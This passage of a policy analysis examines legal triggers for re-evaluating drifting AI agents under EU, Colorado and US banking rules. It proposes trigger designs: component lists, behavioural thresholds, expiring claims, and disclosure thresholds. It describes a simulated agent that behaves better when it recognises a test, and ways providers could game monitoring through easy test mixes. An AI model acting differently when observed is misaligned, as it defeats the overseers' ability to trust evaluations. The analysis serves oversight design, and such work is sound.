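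4. **The company argues that nobody could have discovered the defect.** This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible while the company controlled the product, not on what its own staff knew. Dabas and colleagues have already shown that stored facts about a user's dislike of spending can distort an agent's settings, so the defence looks weak here. Member states may also exclude it for some kinds of product.

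The company might also object that the notes are information, which the directive does not treat as a product. But the defect seems to lie in the software, which allowed a note about bills to override frost protection. If so, the software was defective from the beginning, although the defect only became apparent during the frost.

Under Recital 32 in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, as adopted), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This supports the owner, because the original design choice is enough for liability and the owner doesn't have to find a person who caused the later change.

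Good records can help either the claimant or the provider. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Recital 46 of the directive gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift fail the AI Act's logging requirement. If they are right, the provider of such an agent could find it harder to defend an injury claim once the AI Act's requirements apply.

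Even with the logs, the owner might be unable to explain why a particular note changed the agent's behaviour. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can still rebut the presumption, for instance by running the agent with and without the note and showing that it turns the heating off either way because of a faulty thermometer from another manufacturer.

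A company does not admit a defect by repairing the agent, because under Article 7(3) the existence of a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix drift for fear of helping claimants. Failing to supply an update is riskier, because a manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect that consists of a missing safety update within its control.

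### Can continuous learning be a substantial modification?

The heating agent's owner can win compensation without anyone deciding whether the agent's notes amounted to a substantial modification, but the answer affects how long claims remain possible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the agent went on sale in January 2027 and counted as substantially modified in January 2029, claims could run until January 2039 instead of January 2037. A substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new directive (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

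Recital 40 covers substantial modifications made through software updates or "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", and treats the modified product as newly available when the modification actually occurs. It doesn't make all learning a substantial modification, so an agent that learns when its owner usually gets home may have changed without becoming a new product.

This supports the view that unplanned drift can be a substantial modification under the AI Act. The same legislators adopted both laws in 2024, and in the directive they evidently assumed that a system's own learning could substantially modify it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the act reading, under which only a person's act can count as a substantial modification.

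This support is limited, though, because recitals are not binding and this one belongs to a different law. The directive also provides no independent test for high-risk systems. Article 4(18) treats a modification as substantial if product-safety rules do, and for a high-risk agent those rules include the AI Act. A court that used the directive to interpret the AI Act would therefore be reasoning in a circle.

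If product-safety rules set no threshold, the directive applies much the same test as the first two conditions in the Blue Guide. The product's performance, purpose or type must have changed in an unforeseen way, and the hazard must have changed or the risk increased. Recital 39 lists similar effects as alternatives, but the article requires both and should prevail. An agent that became much slower but no more dangerous would therefore not count as substantially modified.

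The recital's rule on timing suits an update better than gradual drift. If the heating agent adds a sentence to its notes every night, a court would have to decide on which night it became a new product. The first night the notes led the agent to ignore a frost warning would be a sensible choice, but the company could identify that night only if it had kept the logs.

Responsibility is easier to assign under the directive. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability for harm related to a part that the modification did not affect. When an agent changes through learning, there may be no such person, but the original manufacturer remains liable while it controls the software.

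### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that results in a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers of high-risk systems would generally have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days after such a modification became available.

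An employer that added a video-scoring feature to its screening agent, with an obvious risk of bias against people with certain disabilities, would have needed a new assessment within 90 days. If the agent's own notes had created the same bias, the employer could have waited for the next yearly assessment. The yearly assessment would have limited the gap in the rule on deliberate changes, but an employer could still have gone almost a year without reassessing the agent.

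The 2024 act also exempted changes that resulted from continued learning, if the deployer had determined them in its first impact assessment and documented them. That exemption seems unnecessary, because the act covered only deliberate changes, and Colorado's legislators seem to have added it just to be safe. This weakens the argument, made about the EU's AI Act, that legislators would exempt automatic changes only if those changes could otherwise count.

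The 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Critics had argued that the old duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessment, so the old trigger no longer leads to an assessment.

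Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes its main duties as disclosures, explanations after adverse outcomes, rights to correct information and meaningful human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

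A decision about a person triggers these duties, whether or not the system has changed. If hiring counts as a consequential decision, as it did under the 2024 act, a rejected applicant could get an explanation and a human review even if the screening agent had never drifted. The reviews could reveal mistakes the employer would otherwise miss.

They would be a poor way to detect drift, however. Suppose an employer has 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and one in five of those whom the agent wrongly rejects asks for a review. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, reviewers would see about six wrongful rejections a year instead of four. The employer could correct all six without noticing that the error rate had risen.

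### US guidance on bank models

Bank regulators have much longer experience with models that lose accuracy. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to monitor their models, review each one at least once a year and validate material changes. Validation means critically checking whether a model works as expected and where its limits lie.

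On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the less demanding SR 26-2, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under SR 26-2, a bank should still monitor a model's performance even if nobody changes the model. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ongoing monitoring takes account of changes in products, clients, data and market conditions.

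Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of approved borrowers will default, but 3% default when the bank starts lending in a new region. The model hasn't changed. The bank should consider whether to adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one, and it doesn't have to decide whether the model or the borrowers changed. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a rise in errors caused entirely by new applicants is probably not a substantial modification, although the provider's monitoring duties still apply.

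This approach works well for loans because a bank eventually learns which borrowers default. It can then compare its predictions with outcomes, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. The data are still incomplete, since the bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. An employer has even less to compare, because hiring has no outcome as clear as a loan default.

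The guidance applies the same principles to models that a bank buys. A vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but the bank should still check whether the model remains accurate and suitable for its purpose. These checks could reveal that the vendor had changed the model without notice, or that the bank's customers had changed while the model stayed the same.

The duties are weak, however. SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval for validation and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices.

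SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a traditional credit score and an agent that reads the score, requests documents and recommends a decision, the guidance covers the score but not the agent, even though the score's formula stays fixed and the agent's notes may change every day. The bank has to determine the controls for the agent through its own risk management.

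The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. The exclusion seems to reflect uncertainty about the technology more than difficulty in monitoring results. A bank could compare an agent's recommendations with later defaults in much the same way, but this would not reveal other faults, such as requests for documents the agent had no right to see.

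### Deliberate acts and results

When a legal duty begins with a deliberate act, such as releasing an update, the company knows when the duty will begin and can assess the update first. Colorado's 2024 act took this approach, although its 90-day deadline allowed companies to do the assessment after release. The frontier-model laws in California and New York also attach duties to deploying a new or modified model. But such rules tend to miss changes that build up through memory, learning or use.

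A rule that depends on results can cover those changes without anyone having to identify a modification, but only after some harm has occurred. The heating agent's owner has a claim only after the pipe bursts, and the bank learns about its model from borrowers who have already defaulted. The bank can at least look for a decline before its losses become large, whereas a court normally considers a single injury after it has happened.

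The two approaches also lead to different remedies. The rules compared here that clearly cover unplanned drift don't impose an enforceable duty to reassess the whole system. The directive requires compensation, Colorado's new law gives individuals rights over particular decisions, and the bank guidance is voluntary and excludes agents. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to imposing such a duty, because its requirements to test regularly and keep the risk assessment current apply even without a substantial modification.

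Liability may still lead companies to test for drift. A company that sells 100,000 heating agents and expects one in a thousand to cause €8,000 of damage faces €800,000 in claims. Spending €200,000 on tests that prevented half of that damage would save it money. The incentive is much weaker for the screening agent, because the directive doesn't provide compensation for discrimination or lost wages alone. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fill that gap, since a biased agent can still be secure. In the EU, a duty to re-evaluate the agent for biased hiring would therefore have to come mainly from the AI Act, though anti-discrimination law is a separate reason to check for it.

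## How could a re-evaluation trigger for agents be designed?

The AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues point out that it sets no date for them. The Commission can therefore still use the guidelines to shape what prompts a new assessment of an agent, but they can only explain the existing definition. An expiry date for every provider's own assessment, for example, would need new legislation.

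A trigger can depend on the agent's parts, its behaviour, the calendar or some mixture of these.

| Design | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| List of component changes | Planned updates, which the provider can test before release | Faults that leave the listed parts unchanged |
| Behavioural threshold | Drift, whatever its cause | Behaviour that nobody measures |
| Fixed expiry date | Changes that nobody noticed | A fault can last until the date arrives |
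| Combination | Agents that receive updates and also write their own memory | Complexity, and limits that suit the provider |

### A list of component changes

The simplest design lists the parts of an agent that matter, such as its model, instructions, tools and filters, and requires a test whenever one of them changes. Under this rule, xAI would have had to test the July 2025 update that accidentally restored Grok's old instructions.

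Persistent memory is hard to fit into the list. If the list leaves it out, the notes an agent saves can make its behaviour drift without triggering a re-evaluation. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, goes to the other extreme by giving each configuration a digest, a short code computed from the model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits. Changing any of these changes the code, and deVadoss would count every such change as a substantial modification. If 200 employers each had a copy of the screening agent that saved one note per working day, the provider would face 50,000 substantial modifications over a year of 250 working days.

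That is also much broader than the Act's definition, which requires an effect on compliance or the intended purpose. A digest is still an easy way to show whether two copies of an agent are the same, but it would not reveal a fault on the model supplier's servers, because the recorded configuration would be unchanged.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, makes the list more selective. The provider keeps a register of its test results and records which components each result depends on. For the screening agent, the accuracy tests would depend on the model, instructions and notes, while a test of who can log in would not depend on the notes. When a component changes, the provider might only record the change, ask a person to confirm that the result still holds, or repeat the test, depending on how large the change is and how strongly the result depends on that component.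 This saves work only if the provider knows which components affect each result. OpenAI, for example, probably would not have listed its "Nerdy" personality as something that could affect tests of its other personalities.

Aviation has a comparable rule for the software tools that companies use in certifying aircraft. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains, a tool needs requalification if a change alters how its outputs relate to the certification objectives, even if the change looks small. Similarly, adding the three words "prefer unbroken employment" to the screening agent's instructions could invalidate the tests for discrimination.

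### A behavioural threshold

Nannini and colleagues build their trigger into a twelve-step compliance plan. The provider begins by working out how many AI systems it has, since an agent that hands work to three specialist agents could count as one system or four. It then identifies who is responsible for the underlying model and whether the system is high-risk. The next steps cover quality and risk management, data, logging, human oversight, security and other laws, followed by the conformity assessment. The last step is monitoring for drift, for which the paper proposes a minimum:

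1. At set intervals, the provider saves a snapshot of the agent's tools, memory and policies (the rules on what it may do).
2. The provider continuously compares the agent's behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment.
3. If the difference exceeds a set limit, an automatic alarm starts a reassessment.
4. The provider follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification, and documents the decision.

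Snapshots help the provider find out when the drift began. Suppose the provider has saved one every week for six months when the alarm goes off. It can test the agent with the middle snapshot, then with the middle one of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 26 snapshots, five rounds of tests are enough to identify the week of the change, provided the error rate rose in a single step large enough to measure.

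This kind of threshold suits drift because the provider can act without knowing the cause. But an alarm can come late or not at all. In one of deVadoss's simulations, an agent's failure rate rose from 2% to 8%, well above the 5% limit, and the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has published validated methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems. They also leave the intervals and limits to the provider.

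A period without incidents is weak evidence that the limits are working. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, points out that such a period counts as evidence only if the organisation's monitoring could have detected an incident.

### Claims that expire

An expiry date requires the provider to test the agent again even if nobody has noticed a change. Notified bodies' certificates already expire, but the screening agent's provider assesses its own product and faces no such deadline. With a yearly date, if the agent writes a harmful note two weeks after its assessment, the fault can last another 50 weeks. The provider also pays for a test it didn't need if nothing changes all year.

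deVadoss attaches the expiry to a statistical claim. A conformity assessment currently ends in a yes or a no. Under the proposal, the deployer would instead claim that a particular configuration, facing a stated mix of cases, fails less often than a stated limit, with a stated level of confidence, for a stated number of cases. The claim would lapse early if the configuration changed or the monitoring raised an alarm, and a fallback such as human recruiters would take over. Counting cases instead of months makes sense for an agent that learns from its work, because a busy agent has more opportunities to drift.

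In most of the paper's examples, the limit is a 5% failure rate and the auditor checks 400 cases. The agent passes if it fails at most 11 of them. Under this rule, an agent exactly at the limit would pass less than 2.5% of the time. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% about 46%. An agent could therefore lose its approval while still well within the limit.

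Every retest also gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss proposes an error budget, which limits the risk of wrong passes across all the retests. One method halves the permitted risk with each retest, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. Another, called alpha-investing, returns some of the budget whenever an agent passes. It roughly limits the proportion of passes that are wrong, but not the chance of at least one wrong pass.

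deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of testing. In each round, the agent had a 70% chance of being good, with a 2% failure rate, and otherwise sat exactly at the 5% limit.

| Method | Good agents that passed | Chance of at least one wrong pass | Approximate share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the risk each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |
| Same 5% risk every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |

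Halving is too strict for an agent that needs frequent retests. deVadoss rejects the third method because it offers no guarantee over many rounds, although it did slightly better than alpha-investing on every measure in the paper's simulations. The argument for alpha-investing is that its guarantee would still hold if many more of the agents were bad. All the paper's figures come from these simulations, which did not involve a language model.

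An agent can also meet an overall claim while treating a small group badly. If 1% of applicants face a 15% error rate and everyone else faces 2%, the agent passes a 400-case test 85% of the time. deVadoss calculates that a separate guarantee for that group would take about 31,200 cases in total, or 3,120 if the group made up a tenth of applicants. A regulator that wants guarantees for small groups therefore has to require much larger tests, or tests that deliberately include more people from those groups.

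### How many changes to exempt

CERRE worries more that an overly broad trigger would discourage companies from improving their systems, so it wants routine updates to be exempt as a rule.

Its other recommendations mostly ask the Commission for clarity:

- How far a system's purpose can widen before it counts as a new one
- How the rules apply to general-purpose and agentic systems that never had an initial assessment
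- Where testing ends and release begins
- What companies in the supply chain must tell each other about changes
- How to comply when different EU laws define the same term differently

CERRE would support numerical thresholds where feasible, as long as they don't favour one technology over another. Microsoft and other corporate members that supported the paper's series or contributed input could save money under a narrow trigger, but regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups also discussed the drafts.

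A provider could make a large change in many small, exempt steps. CERRE suggests a periodic check for such cases, which would be safer if it tested the current agent against its original baseline instead of reviewing a list of past updates. Changes that look harmless separately can interact, as they did in GPT-4o, and a list of updates would leave out the notes the agent writes for itself. The test need not discourage improvements, because the provider could still release minor updates between checks.

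### A combined trigger for the screening agent

*R-BED* and *AI-GRACE* both match the response to the change. Under *AI-GRACE*, a change in an agent's behaviour, model, tools, data or authority triggers a targeted reassessment. The organisation can restrict or suspend the agent in the meantime, but must make a new decision before letting it do more.

A combined trigger for the screening agent might look like this. The limits are only examples, and current law does not require all of these responses.

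| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent saves a note on a permitted subject, such as foreign degrees | Log entry |
| A security patch leaves the model, its instructions and its inputs unchanged | Log entry |
| The provider rewrites the instructions or adds a filter | Targeted retest before release, or within a week for an urgent security fix |
| Wrongful rejections exceed 2.5% in a monthly test | Targeted retest |
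| The agent skips the degree search for over 10% of applicants with foreign degrees | Targeted retest |
| The provider replaces the model in a way that the original assessment did not cover | Full assessment before release |
| An employer wants to use the agent for promotions | Full assessment before use |
| A retest confirms the higher error rate, and restoring the old notes doesn't reduce it | Full assessment |
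| Twelve months have passed since the last full assessment | Full assessment |
| The error rate for any group of applicants is more than 5 points above its baseline | Suspension until the provider corrects the fault |

For the agent that stopped looking up many foreign degrees, the skipped searches would lead to a retest, and the 10-point rise in wrongful rejections among applicants with those degrees would lead to suspension. The other 199 employers could keep using their copies unless tests found the same fault. An overall limit of 2.5% might also have caught the problem, but it would not have shown how badly the agent was treating one group.

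The first response to an alarm has to take little work. Monthly tests of 200 copies add up to 2,400 tests a year, and if each has an 8% chance of a false alarm, the provider can expect about 190 false alarms a year. Repeating each failed test on different CVs would reduce that to about 15, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a real rise to 3% in any one month from 85% to about 72%.

Suspending an agent is also expensive, and deVadoss criticises incident statistics that count an agent's failures but ignore the cost of replacing it. In one simulation, the agent's failure rate jumped to 20%, and switching to a fallback with a 1% failure rate cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if the fallback's cost per task was more than 19% of the harm from one failure, the switch cost more than it saved. This calculation measures recruiters' wages and applicants' lost chances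 on the same scale. Under the AI Act, however, the employer must suspend a dangerous agent whatever the replacement costs.

### Costs and urgent fixes

Little public information exists on what a reassessment would cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. If each reassessment cost that much, reassessing a system after each of twelve updates a year would cost about €286,000 to €485,000. The actual total should be lower, because a provider can reuse tests of anything an update doesn't affect.

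Frequent monitoring can also become expensive. If the provider tests 200 copies every month on 1,400 CVs each, the agents process 3.36 million test CVs a year. At five cents each, that costs €168,000. The provider could save money by testing a copy more often when its notes or tool use have changed a lot, and less often when they haven't.

A rule that requires tests before release could leave a known security hole open while the tests run. The rule could avoid this by using *AI-GRACE*'s distinction between restricting an agent and expanding its powers. The provider could block a tool or filter out an attack at once and test the result within a week, but would have to test any new power before releasing it. Restrictions still need testing because they can have side effects, as when the privacy filter removes an applicant's explanation of a career gap.

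Sometimes the agent needs a new assessment because its environment has changed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of the Cyber Resilience Act, proposes that a material shift in the threats to a product should reopen its assessment even without a substantial modification. If attackers found a new way to hide instructions in CVs, the screening agent could become unsafe even if its software and its behaviour on the old tests stayed the same. None of the events in the table would cover this, so the provider would need to add one that does.

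### Privacy of stored memory

Snapshots preserve everything in the agent's notes, which may include personal details about applicants and recruiters' opinions of them. Nannini and colleagues argue that data protection law and the AI Act both favour memory that is limited, auditable and erasable. The two laws still conflict over old snapshots. If an applicant is entitled to have their data erased, the provider may have to remove it from every snapshot, and can then no longer rerun the agent exactly as it was.

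The provider can avoid much of this conflict by controlling what the agent writes down. For example, a note on which foreign degrees match local ones doesn't need to include names. If the provider has to delete a snapshot, it could keep the digest, which would show that the memory had changed but not how.

### Who chooses the limits

A provider that designs its own trigger can make it unlikely to fire by setting a high limit or testing the agent on easy cases. If the agent's error rate is 1% for conventional CVs and 11% for unusual ones, as before, a test with only 5% unusual CVs gives an overall rate of 1.5%, even if the rate for an employer's real mix of applicants is 3%.

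deVadoss would make the deployer declare its mix of cases and pay a penalty that grows with the difference between that mix and the real one. In the simulations, agents that exceeded the failure limit had a 0.2% chance of passing when deployers described the mix honestly. When deployers could choose a favourable mix without a penalty, the chance rose to 46%. A strong penalty brought unjustified passes back down to about 0.2%. Someone has to see the real cases to impose the penalty, and deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores but leaves open who would supervise them.

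An agent might also behave better when it recognises a test. To prevent this, an auditor could secretly choose a sample of upcoming real cases and then check the agent's decisions in them. The auditor would publish a sealed record of the selection beforehand, to prove that nobody picked the cases after seeing the results. deVadoss simulated an agent with a true failure rate of 6% that recognised every ordinary test and then failed 60% less often. It passed 74% of the ordinary tests but only 0.2% of the secret ones.

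Independent checks would reduce the provider's control further. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that outside bodies verify an AI tool for a defined use, along with the data and other tools that affect its results. A finding would not automatically apply to a new workflow or group of users, and the checks would continue after deployment. Such a body could approve the screening agent's limits before the agent goes on sale, much as the FDA reviews the pass marks in a medical device's change control plan.

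### What people need to know about a change

A change to an agent can matter to the people who rely on it even if the agent stays within every limit. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine an AI system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but changes its recommendations for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the change keeps a patient under observation instead of arranging a transfer, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

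Their solution is a separate, lower threshold for telling users:

Disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

Here m₀ is a set of measurements taken when the system was first deployed, mᵢ is the same set after update i, and Δ is the difference between them. The threshold ε lies inside the limits that would prompt a reassessment. Suppose an update to the screening agent lowers its overall error rate from 2% to 1.8%, raises the rate for applicants over fifty from 2% to 3.5%, and raises the share of skipped degree searches from 5% to 6%. Adding the sizes of the changes gives 0.2 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.7 percentage points. With a threshold of 2 points, the provider would have to tell employers, even though the agent had become more accurate overall.

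The rule always compares the agent with its original baseline, so a series of small updates cannot add up to a large change without triggering re-evaluation. However, the result depends on which measurements the provider includes and how it weights them, which Ferrario and Hatherley leave to be decided case by case.

They also recommend giving different people different amounts of detail. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short notice on the screen they already use, giving the date of the update and warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Managers would receive a summary, and auditors would receive the full records. Users or their organisations would confirm receipt, so that it was clear afterwards who knew what.

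The paper says little about the people affected by the decisions. A recruiter who uses the screening agent every day comes to expect certain behaviour, which an update can change, but an applicant may encounter the agent only once and has nothing to compare it with. A notice about a new version would mean little to that applicant. It would be more useful to tell applicants that an agent had assessed their application and, if the provider later found a fault, that the fault might have affected the decision and how to ask for a review. To do this, the employer has to record which version of the agent and its notes produced each rejection.
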